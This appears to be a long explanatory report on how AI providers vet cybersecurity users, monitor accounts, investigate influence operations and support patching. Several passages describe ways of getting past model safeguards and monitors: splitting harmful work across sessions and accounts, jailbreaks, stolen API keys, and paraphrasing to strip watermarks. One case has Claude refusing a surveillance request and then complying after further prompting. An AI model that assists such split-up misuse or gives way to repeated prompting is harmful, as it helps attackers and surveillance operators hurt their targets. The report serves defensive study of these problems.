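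Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must also prove their identity through a government ID check run by the company Persona, and that OpenAI considers other signals, such as the health of their device. Since 1 September 2026, they have also had to log in with a physical security key, which stores a secret that a phishing site cannot easily capture. Members without a key return to the standard safeguards.

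Approval applies only to a named workspace or project. Members may use the access for internal work on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, but may not resell it or build it into a product for their customers. Companies that want to do that need a separate partnership.

Each member belongs to one of two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for routine defence, such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, while Daybreak Red is for advanced testing and research into flaws. The table gives the rules as of late November 2026.

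| Model | Without Daybreak | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
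| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Individuals cannot apply for Red. An independent researcher can therefore get looser safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but normally not on any version of Astra. Even Red organisations need further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Only a small number of customers had it at launch in November, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026).

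After approval, the restrictions stay in place until an administrator turns Daybreak on for particular users or projects and the user then enables it for the request. Keeping it off by default limits accidents, since an engineer who asks an agent to tidy up some files does not need a model that will write exploits.

OpenAI continues to monitor approved accounts, and some safeguards apply even in Red. OpenAI also encourages members to use the auto-review setting, which checks an agent's riskier actions before the agent takes them. An agent can exceed its authorization, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the limits that researchers set.

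### What the tiers unlock

OpenAI tested how often its models would respond to advanced cybersecurity requests, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the results:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
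| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue removed the separate classifiers that screen cybersecurity requests, which raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point. The model's own training alone blocked 98% of these requests. Because most of the restriction was in the model's weights, OpenAI had to train another model to lift it.

The balance can differ between models. Looser safeguards were enough to make Astra complete most requests for exploit code.

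The classifiers and the model probably block many of the same requests, so removing one layer has little effect while the other still works. Classifiers matter more when a jailbreak gets past the model, so the small difference does not show that they are useless. The test also covered only the most sensitive kind of work, so Blue can still be useful for other work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from several companies' models, and Blue removes one cause of these refusals.

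GPT-5.6-Cyber differs from GPT-5.6 Sol more in which requests it refuses than in skill. It did better on one test of writing exploits and one of finding previously unknown flaws. Sol did better on a harder exploit test with the standard step limit, and on a second test of finding flaws. OpenAI attributes the latter result to GPT-5.6-Cyber's sometimes shorter and less detailed reports. Since many jailbreaks worked on Sol in OpenAI's tests, a dishonest Blue member could get much of what Red offers without applying for it. Account monitoring might still catch such a member, but Blue needs careful vetting too.

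### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic asks for more evidence as the work becomes more dangerous.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
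| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a company's in-house team must name its leader, document the company's security programme and show evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certificates. A small testing firm without formal accreditation can qualify if it is at least a year old, employs two certified testers and can show recent work. Every Red Team applicant must also attest that it conducts background checks. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

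Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. It normally keeps records of members' use to look for misuse. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, and Anthropic largely has to trust that confirmation.

### How access checks fail

Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They belonged to a private Discord group, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The group used the access of one member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and guessed where the model was. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported about two weeks later that the group still had access but had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found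 no effect on its core systems. Although Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully, the model's security also depended on the care taken by every supplier that could reach it.

Attackers more often steal access from customers. A program usually identifies itself to an AI provider with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Customers sometimes leave keys in public code or apps by mistake, and anyone who finds one can use the account. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic writes that a stolen key gives criminals something to sell, computing that someone else pays for, and a way to hide, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. Checking the owner's identity doesn't prevent this, because the owner is genuine.

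A Russian-speaking criminal group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 targeted the AI industry. The group had previously broken into hotel booking and financial companies, and in one case sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for stolen data. It then tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing its keys for several model providers, and used those keys to continue attacking that company and others. Within about four days, the group had attacked roughly 30 AI companies in a similar way.

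The group said it wanted to use an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model, and all of them failed. The stolen keys belonged to Anthropic's customers, and the group never broke into Anthropic's systems. A stolen key gives a thief only the access its owner has, so a provider can protect an unreleased model by giving almost nobody access. Protecting a model is much harder when thousands of verified customers can use it, because any of their keys could be stolen.

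GTG-50020 also exploited identity checks. It sent victims to imitation verification pages that passed their details on to a real check. When the victims completed the check, the group captured their documents and the verified session, which it used to enter the service. The check correctly identified the victim but gave the group access. AI providers that verify customers online have to guard against the same attack.

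GTG-50021, a group whose members spoke Russian and Ukrainian, sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic login details to sell to other resellers, which could give later buyers real access to Claude. If a provider bans one reseller, the same stolen accounts may still be used through another.

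Some criminals could pass a check of their work because they also do legitimate security research. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have earned rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the affiliate had also broken into and extorted. Anthropic invites people who hunt for such rewards to apply for Defense Access, but a record of useful reports is better evidence of skill than of good intentions.

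Beyond a certain point, better account security does more to keep criminals out than stricter vetting. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 people apply for looser safeguards and 1,000 of them are criminals. A check that approves 95% of the honest applicants and 5% of the criminals admits 8,550 honest people and 50 criminals, so about 0.6% of the approved accounts are malicious. If thieves then take over 1% of the honest accounts, they gain about 86, more than the 50 that criminals got through the check.

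OpenAI and Anthropic have both tightened account security. OpenAI's physical keys protect individuals' logins, and GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered, so a stolen API key should not work from a thief's computer. Anthropic requires Defense Access members to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and will stop allowing API keys in that tier on 15 December 2026. It already requires members of the two higher tiers to turn off API keys in its developer console.

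If keys had expired after seven days, the three weeks of attacks made with one stolen key would have lasted a week at most, unless the thieves could also steal the replacement. Some criminals can steal replacement credentials. Anthropic found criminals whose fake AI software stayed on victims' devices and collected new login sessions after the victims had reset the old ones. An attacker inside a verified company's network could also send requests from its registered addresses.

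None of the cyberattackers in Anthropic's September report used Fable or Mythos models. That is encouraging, but all the cases happened before Anthropic widened access to Mythos in October, and the company can report only the misuse it detects.

### Who counts as a defender

The main argument for verified access is that it gives defenders a head start before open-weight models catch up, usually within months. People outside the programmes benefit too. If the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw in Linux, everyone who installs the update is safer, including hospitals that are not part of Glasswing. This is a good reason to start with organisations that maintain widely used software.

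A head start helps much less with systems that only their owners can repair. Microsoft will not check a small bank's custom website or notice that a town council left an old server connected to the internet. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that high costs and changing access rules made it nearly impossible for small and medium-sized firms to use the most advanced American models consistently. At Mythos Preview's prices of $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, a search that read 100 million tokens and wrote 10 million would cost $3,750. JPMorganChase could easily afford that, but it would be a serious expense for a volunteer project without credits.

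Experts told Axios that firms could defend themselves without the most advanced models, which fits Epoch AI's finding that earlier models were already good at spotting flaws. Small teams may need help installing fixes more than they need Mythos. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the company has also offered defenders $1 billion in credits, and the intended recipients include local governments, community banks and nonprofits. Credits make the models cheaper, but a town with no security staff still has to find someone to use them.

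Independent researchers can get some access quickly. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes having a request blocked by Claude and getting approval for dual-use work a few days after registering. But neither company lets individuals apply for the tier meant for developing exploits, however good their record. Researchers who report flaws under a pseudonym also have to give a company their real identity, which could deter those who fear a lawsuit or their own government.

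Poorer countries face further obstacles. Anthropic added 150 organisations to Glasswing, but most countries still gained no new partner. Choosing organisations whose failure could affect 100 million people also favours large countries and global companies. A power company that supplies every home in a country of 10 million people falls far short of that figure, even though an attack on it could be a national disaster.

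An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page said that the company considered the local legal environment and the risk that someone could force an organisation to hand over its access. It also said the company would be more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. These concerns are reasonable, since a government could use a hospital's account for espionage. But they could also lead the company to exclude hospitals in repressive countries because of what their governments might do. The current page doesn't list these factors, so rejected applicants have less information about why they may have been turned down.

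These decisions also affect competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new source of advantage in the security industry. OpenAI lets companies such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build Daybreak's models into their products, and a rival without that permission has to offer a weaker product. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in which other firms get their best models.

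The provider is well placed to decide who gets access because it knows its models and can act quickly. But Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and a rejected applicant can only wait seven days and apply to Anthropic again. Even public agencies depend on these decisions. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), CISA, the US agency that helps protect the country's civilian networks, did not have Mythos Preview two weeks after its launch, although Anthropic had briefed it on the model.

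## Monitoring accounts and shutting down operations

Providers usually check a customer's identity once, and most classifiers evaluate one conversation at a time. Some misuse is visible only in the activity of an account, or a group of accounts, over days or weeks. Providers therefore search their records for suspicious patterns and employ investigators to follow up on them.

### Why providers look beyond single requests

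Anthropic found an Iranian operator building malware and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. It refused less consistently when the operator split the work into ordinary web-development tasks and spread them over smaller sessions. The operator also divided the work among 16 one-person organisations, all on free accounts.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much splitting a task helps users get around a model's refusals. They wrote 50 difficult biology questions that well-guarded models refuse and weak models get wrong. When they asked GPT-5 directly, it answered 1.3% correctly. When a weak model broke each question into harmless-looking parts, sent those to GPT-5 and combined the answers, the two models together got 50.6% right. The questions were multiple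 choice, so guessing accounts for some of that.

The researchers then tried to detect the attacks, scoring each detector by the chance that it would rank a random harmful item above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A standard safety classifier that saw one fragment at a time scored 0.60. The researchers also kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from each user's history and had a model judge them together. One model, Llama-3-70B, improved from 0.71 to 0.86 with this history. Attackers could still increase false positives by mixing in many harmless requests.

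*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that a provider can stop or escalate only a small share of harmless traffic, so the share of misuse a monitor catches means little without its false-positive rate.

### How an investigation starts

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations or groups of related operations. The company found seven through its own detection systems and investigations, and two through outside tips.

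In the case of the Malaysian election platform, Anthropic's own systems flagged the account, and investigators used the web domains, server addresses and fake profiles they recovered from it to map the rest of the operation. Anthropic says its systems can detect signals produced when people plan a campaign, choose targets or write material, often before anything appears in public.

Anthropic began reviewing the Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which investigate Russian activity in Africa and also confirmed the identities of the people involved. In a case in Kenya, OpenAI noticed a banned operator returning to its service and told Anthropic, which then found the operator's Claude account.

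Internal detection can stop an operation early, but it works best on behaviour that someone has already set it up to detect. An outside tip can expose an operation that the provider's detectors missed, though usually only after someone else has noticed it. The radio operation was the only one of the nine that Anthropic placed in Category Four of the Breakout Scale. This single case suggests that internal detection can miss even an operation with a real audience.

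A blocked request can also start an investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Investigators followed up and found a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

### Linking accounts and identifying the operator

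Investigators next look for other accounts run by the same people, using clues such as shared infrastructure and repeated behaviour. The French agency LKM Company hosted about 70 supposedly independent news sites behind a single deployment, which let Anthropic trace them all to one account. The producer of fake news in Bangladesh used 29 accounts, but his program always requested the same number of headlines, stories and image prompts.

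Shared infrastructure can also mislead investigators into linking unrelated users. Anthropic found that some of the fraudulent accounts it attributed to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because all three companies used the same resellers. Two customers of one VPN (a service that hides a user's location) may likewise have no connection to each other. Investigators therefore need several kinds of evidence before they treat accounts as one operation.

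Operators often reveal who they are in conversation. Staff of three Iranian propaganda institutions used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to access Claude, then repeatedly told it where they worked and what their jobs were. Their documents carried official branding, and public sources confirmed some of their roles.

Investigators need to check what users say about themselves. In June 2025, OpenAI described a Chinese network it called "Sneer Review". One user in the network claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI had no independent evidence for this. It had better evidence of what the network did, because the operators had asked ChatGPT to draft a performance review of their campaign, and the steps in the review closely matched what investigators saw on social media.

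Providers often cannot determine exactly who is behind an operation. In the 2026 campaign against American tariffs, the users' vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to. A provider can close an account for breaking its rules without knowing this, but it needs much stronger evidence to accuse a government in public.

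### Bans and warnings

A ban stops an operator from using the accounts that investigators have found. Anthropic then builds detectors for the operation's habits, so it can more quickly spot new accounts that behave the same way. This makes returning harder, because the operator has to change its methods as well as its email address.

Providers also share technical clues, such as domains, server addresses and the names of fake profiles. A social media company can use these to remove accounts that the AI provider cannot. In the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic contacted victims, governments and other companies, because closing a Claude account does not change a stolen password or remove an intruder from a network.

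Warnings to other AI companies matter when an operator uses several models. A Chinese studio that ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps used Claude for conversations, a second company's model to suggest replies to its human workers, and an image model to make profile pictures. Anthropic told the other providers what it had found. It also told Apple and Google how the apps evaded app store review and which publisher identities the studio used.

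### What model providers and social platforms can see

| Evidence | Model provider | Social media platform |
|---|---|---|
| Plans, instructions and drafts | Sees them if the operator used its model | Rarely sees them |
| Logins and devices behind the fake profiles | Rarely sees them | Sees them |
| Posts written by hand or with another model | Sees only what is public | Sees them |
| Whether the audience is real | Has to estimate from public figures | Has better evidence, though not certainty |

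"Sneer Review" shows the value of the provider's records. The network posted a TikTok video that falsely accused the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch of appearing in a pornographic film. The video displayed 199 comments, and OpenAI's records showed that the network had generated 220 for it. Someone looking only at TikTok might have mistaken the comments for public outrage. OpenAI could tell that most of them were probably fake, but not how many of the likes on the network's videos were genuine.

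In the Philippines, dozens of TikTok accounts posted short comments supporting President Marcos. OpenAI connected the campaign to a marketing company, Comm&Sense, which had also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for it. The pitches explained the purpose of the campaign's five TikTok channels, which nobody could have learned from the comments alone.

Investigators can sometimes use public posts to find accounts that they could not find in a provider's records. OpenAI found some X accounts falsely claiming that hackers had obtained their ChatGPT data. None appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so a search of ChatGPT accounts would have missed them. Investigators noticed them because they repeatedly reposted and replied to accounts in the campaign against American tariffs. X seems to have suspended many of them without OpenAI's help.

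Using AI throughout an operation exposes more of it to investigators. OpenAI made this point about fraudulent job applicants whose methods resembled North Korean schemes. The applicants used ChatGPT to write CVs, recruit contractors and research ways to control company laptops remotely, so investigators could see each step. OpenAI still could not tell how many of the applicants were hired.

### Work that investigators cannot connect

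An attacker can split a job among several accounts so that none of them looks suspicious. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a set of hard security exercises. A model that could solve none of them alone divided the work among stronger agents, each of which received only a narrow task that looked like routine engineering. Together they solved 37% to 40% of the exercises. A monitor that checked each session separately caught only about 20% of these attacks, but nearly all attacks that stayed within one session.

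The researchers then built a monitor that compares sessions across accounts. It gives each session a suspicion score and groups sessions that involve similar work. If enough moderately suspicious sessions collect in one group, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together. This monitor caught the distributed attacks about 30% earlier than the standard one and caused almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

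Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The main tests used 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and a commercial provider's ratio is probably much higher. The result is encouraging, but it comes from simulated traffic.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) that a provider that cannot connect an attacker's accounts can strengthen its protection only by blocking more honest users, if honest requests come from equally unfamiliar accounts. This is a reason to make new identities harder to obtain, although identity checks have their own weaknesses.

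An operation is even harder to piece together when it runs through several AI companies. The French-speaking hacktivist had agents check findings from different AI models, and each provider could see only its own part. Providers can share clues about an operation they have already noticed, but they can hardly pool all their customers' conversations to look for patterns.

An attacker using a stolen key hides among a real customer's requests. The provider may notice a sudden change, such as a shop's customer-service account starting to scan networks, but the same activity could be much harder to notice among a software company's normal work. Banning the account would also punish the victim, so the provider has to disable the stolen key and warn its owner, who may need time to find out how it leaked.

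A provider also cannot see what happens on an operator's own machines. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with the engineering but did not shut down the finished platform, which runs on local models.

### Operators who come back

In August 2024 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to STORM-2035, an influence operation it linked to Iran. The operation later returned, and OpenAI listed it as "recidivist" in its June 2025 threat report. OpenAI also believes the operator of the Philippine comment campaign tried several times to regain access after first being banned.

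Large operations may have replacement accounts ready. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. After Anthropic shut down the covert research platform in May 2026, its operator regained access within days and was soon using subscriptions registered under new identities.

Bans are still useful when operators return, because rebuilding accounts takes time and money, and operators who repeat old habits give investigators another chance to catch them. But the number of closed accounts is a poor measure of success, since one persistent operator can add dozens to the total. A better measure would be how long an operator stays away or has to use a weaker model.

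### What threat reports can prove

A well-documented case proves that a kind of operation has happened, but not how common it is. Anthropic says that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them because they were notable or new. Even if nine out of ten published cases involve agents, the share among all attackers could be far lower. The 832-account study covers many more attackers, but it also includes only those Anthropic caught.

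Outsiders can check parts of these reports by visiting a fake news site, looking up who registered its domain, or comparing a published post with a quotation in the report. But they usually cannot inspect the prompts, so they cannot judge whether a provider has exaggerated the model's role or left out a failure. Anthropic admits some failures. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a request at first but complied after further prompting, and in another it complied across many sessions.

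According to the September report, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. This could have several explanations.

Zhipu's failed attempt to distil Fable's hacking skills is fairly direct evidence that safeguards can thwart a determined user, although Zhipu was collecting training data rather than breaking into a network.

Attackers may also have chosen other models, as Zhipu then did. This would be consistent with effective safeguards, which give attackers a reason to switch. How much switching protects potential victims depends on how much weaker the other models are. The attackers in the September report did serious damage with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

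There may also have been too little time for a case to appear. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026, but Fable went on sale only in June and was offline for part of that month. If the safeguards had no effect, and Fable and Mythos handled a tenth of Claude's traffic during the last third of the period, then on average only 0.2 of the six groups in the report's main cyber section would have used them (6 × 1/3 × 1/10). The one-tenth figure is invented, but it illustrates why finding no cases would be unsurprising even if the safeguards were useless. However, criminals want strong models. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, so the best model on sale should have attracted more attackers than its share of traffic would suggest.

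Finally, Anthropic may have missed some cases. An attacker skilled enough to get past Fable's classifiers might also be good at avoiding investigators.

The Zhipu case makes it likely that the safeguards had some effect, but the report does not show how much. Figures for blocked attempts and total use of each model would help measure the effect. A provider could also estimate how much it misses by having testers run simulated operations from ordinary accounts and counting how many its investigators find.

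### The privacy cost

Investigators can compare old conversations only if the provider has kept them. On 9 June 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs from Fable 5, Mythos 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule mainly affected organisations with zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store their prompts or the model's answers.

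Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) told businesses that Anthropic's data retention rule overrode their no-retention agreements and that they could not opt out, though they could still use Anthropic's earlier models on the old terms. Anthropic promised not to train new models on the stored data and to log every time an employee looked at it. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes the data unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

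The covert research platform shows why Anthropic wanted the rule. It sent its traffic through a no-retention service, which hid the content and still let its users reach Claude after the bans. But if the steps of an attack are six weeks apart and none looks suspicious by itself, the 30-day record of each step will be gone before the next one begins.

Many companies objected, and Anthropic changed course less than three months after the launch, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's new option, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, still retains data for monitoring but lets customers keep it in cloud storage they control, so the headline slightly overstates the change. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in late November that enterprise customers could now store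 data this way. In August, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system meant to monitor use without keeping prompts or outputs.

These arrangements reduce the risk that a provider's employee, or a thief who breaks into the provider, will read a customer's secrets. Software still has to read the conversations to monitor them. The arrangements may also make investigations harder, because linking accounts requires comparing different customers' activity, and an investigator cannot easily do that when each customer holds its own records.

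Monitoring can also lead investigators to innocent people. A journalist exposing an influence operation may paste in hundreds of propaganda posts, ask for translations and collect details about the people behind them. A security researcher may spend weeks analyzing malware. An Iranian dissident may need a VPN and a foreign phone number to reach Claude, just as the state propagandists did.

As with classifiers, most of the accounts that a monitor flags may belong to honest users, because malicious users are rare. Employees can avoid most mistaken bans by reviewing each case first, but they then have to read the private conversations of many honest users.

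Reviewing a journalist's account may do harm even if the account is cleared, because the conversations could identify a confidential source. Providers can also keep flagged conversations well beyond 30 days, and they pass some of what they find to governments. Anthropic's September report does not give the number of honest users its investigators reviewed or banned by mistake, so outsiders cannot weigh the harm to those users against the benefit of stopping the operations.

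## Defences outside the model

When someone runs an open-weight model at home, no provider can block their requests or close their account. But the output still has to reach a social media feed, a website or a company's network, and the people who run those systems can defend them without knowing which model the attacker used.

### Removing networks for how they behave

Social media companies ban what Meta calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which fake accounts work together to mislead people about who is speaking. Investigators look for accounts that share devices or login addresses, were created in batches, or repeatedly promote the same links. One simple test is to divide the number of links that both accounts in a pair have shared by the number that either has shared. If each shared 50 links in a month and 40 were the same, the score is 40/60, or 0.67. Two unrelated accounts with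 only five of their 50 links in common would score 5/95, or 0.05. Investigators then examine groups of accounts with high scores.

AI can give every account its own writing style, but the accounts still have to push the same message. In early 2025 Meta removed 658 Facebook accounts from one network aimed at people in Romania. Such counts don't show how many networks Meta missed or how many genuine users it banned, and platforms rarely publish either figure. Mistakes are likely, because fan clubs and protest movements also share the same links at the same time.

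Banning accounts works better where new ones are expensive. Researchers at the University of Cambridge tracked what sellers charged to verify a fake account by text message in the year to July 2025. The average was $0.26 with an American phone number and $4.93 with a Japanese one. At those prices, replacing the Malaysian platform's thousand accounts would cost $260 or $4,930, neither of which would stop a government.

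### Signed records for images and video

Content Credentials, an industry standard for images and video, attaches a signed record to a file. The camera or editing program computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It then uses a secret key to sign the hash and details of how the file was made. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the record is intact.

A valid signature proves where the record came from but doesn't prove that the scene was real, since someone can photograph a screen with a signing camera. In 2025 a photographer found that one Nikon camera would sign as authentic an image it had not captured, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued.

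A much more common failure is that the record is lost. Screenshots don't include it, and many platforms delete it when they process an upload. When The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it was artificial, through a notice in the description. The publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated items across several platforms that year, and the platforms correctly labelled only about 30%.

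A missing label is therefore very weak evidence that an image is real. If 20% of the images in a feed are AI-generated and platforms label 30% of those, 14 in every 94 unlabelled images are still AI-generated, or about 15%. For images from a propagandist who strips every record, the missing label provides no information. Most genuine photographs have no signed record either. Partial labelling may even mislead people. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made readers more likely to believe the false ones without warnings.

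### Watermarks and detectors for text

Text has no camera to sign it, so some developers add a statistical watermark as the model writes. In a design that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key divides the vocabulary into favoured and other tokens before each new token, and the program nudges the model towards the favoured ones. A detector with the key counts them and calculates

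*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*γ*(1 − *γ*)*T*)

where *T* is the number of tokens, *g* is the number of favoured ones, and *γ* is the share that would be favoured by chance. If half the vocabulary is favoured and 130 of 200 tokens come from that half, *z* is 4.2, which unmarked text would reach less than once in 50,000 times. In a post of 20 tokens, the same proportion is 13 favoured tokens, and chance alone produces at least that many about 13% of the time. Watermarks therefore suit articles much better than the short comments that fake accounts usually post.

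An operator can weaken a watermark by having another model paraphrase the text. With an open-weight model, the operator can usually switch off the code that adds it.

Detectors that need no watermark look for patterns typical of AI writing. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three commercial detectors and one open-source detector in 2025. The best commercial one had false positive and false negative rates close to zero, even on passages of under 50 words, while the open-source one did far worse. The best detector is a large improvement on earlier ones, but its accuracy on known models may not carry over to a model that someone has fine-tuned to evade detection.

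Even a perfect detector of AI-generated text would not show whether a source is deceptive, which is what matters in most influence operations. It would flag a genuine residents' association that used AI to polish its leaflet, and miss the scholarship that the International Burke Institute copied from human authors. Platforms can use a detector's results as one clue that accounts are connected, but those results are poor grounds for removing a post.

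### What readers do with a label

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain in experiments published in 2024. Labelling a headline as AI-generated reduced people's belief in it and their willingness to share it, whether or not it was true. Labelling a headline as false had about three times the effect. AI labels would slow some propaganda, but they would also penalise accurate reporting that an editor had translated with AI.

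Labels saying who wrote a message did not significantly change how persuasive it was in a 2025 experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues. They showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some participants were told that an AI had written the messages, some that a human expert had, and the rest were not told who the author was. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels also had no significant effect on judgements of accuracy or willingness to share.

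The two results are compatible, because readers can judge an argument's reasons for themselves but have to trust the source of a bare headline. Neither experiment tested a label naming a hidden sponsor, which would address the deception more directly. Covert operators will not add either kind of label, even where the law requires one.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Fixing a software flaw also protects against attacks that exploit it, whichever model the attacker uses. Someone has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real, write a fix and release it, and then every user has to install it. AI has sped up finding flaws much more than the other steps.

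The best public record is Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of flaws its models have found in open-source software. The May figures below come from a copy quoted by the security website Openwall (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

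Over those five months, Anthropic reported about 6.6 flaws for every one that maintainers patched. Its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic calls this human review the "rate limiting step". It had sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without the outside check, so some of the reported flaws that remain unpatched may be false alarms.

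These figures exclude the more than 10,000 serious flaws that Project Glasswing's partners had found in their own software by May. Anthropic did not give a total for those the partners had fixed. Individual partners did better than the open-source projects. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. A company can assign paid staff to its own code, while some volunteer maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down to give them more time to write patches. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

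OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits run Patch the Planet, which pays security engineers to help fix bugs in open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the engineers submitted 64 proposed code changes to 19 projects in the first week. A later count by the firm lists 2,036 potential bugs reported, 1,357 confirmed and 466 fixed, or 23% of those reported, compared with 12% on Anthropic's dashboard. The programmes cover different projects and count bugs differently, but sending a tested fix with the report probably helps. OpenAI cites research showing that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year.

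OpenAI also reported in June that users of Codex Security, its scanning tool, had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and that software had judged another 500,000 to be fixed. These numbers show that AI-assisted patching can work on a large scale, but they are a poor measure of the danger averted, since a finding can be trivial.

### Doubts about the counts

The security expert Bruce Schneier found the Glasswing data "fishy". In his *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, because those details would help attackers. It publishes a hash of each finding instead, so outsiders can later check that nobody has altered the record.

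The totals reported for Anthropic's Glasswing project may be wrong. About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while the detailed ledger listed 202. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Exaggerated ratings could lead a maintainer with time for only one repair that week to choose the wrong one.

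Discoveries of serious flaws have clearly surged. In June 2026, the number disclosed at the 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracks was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

### How quickly attackers use flaws

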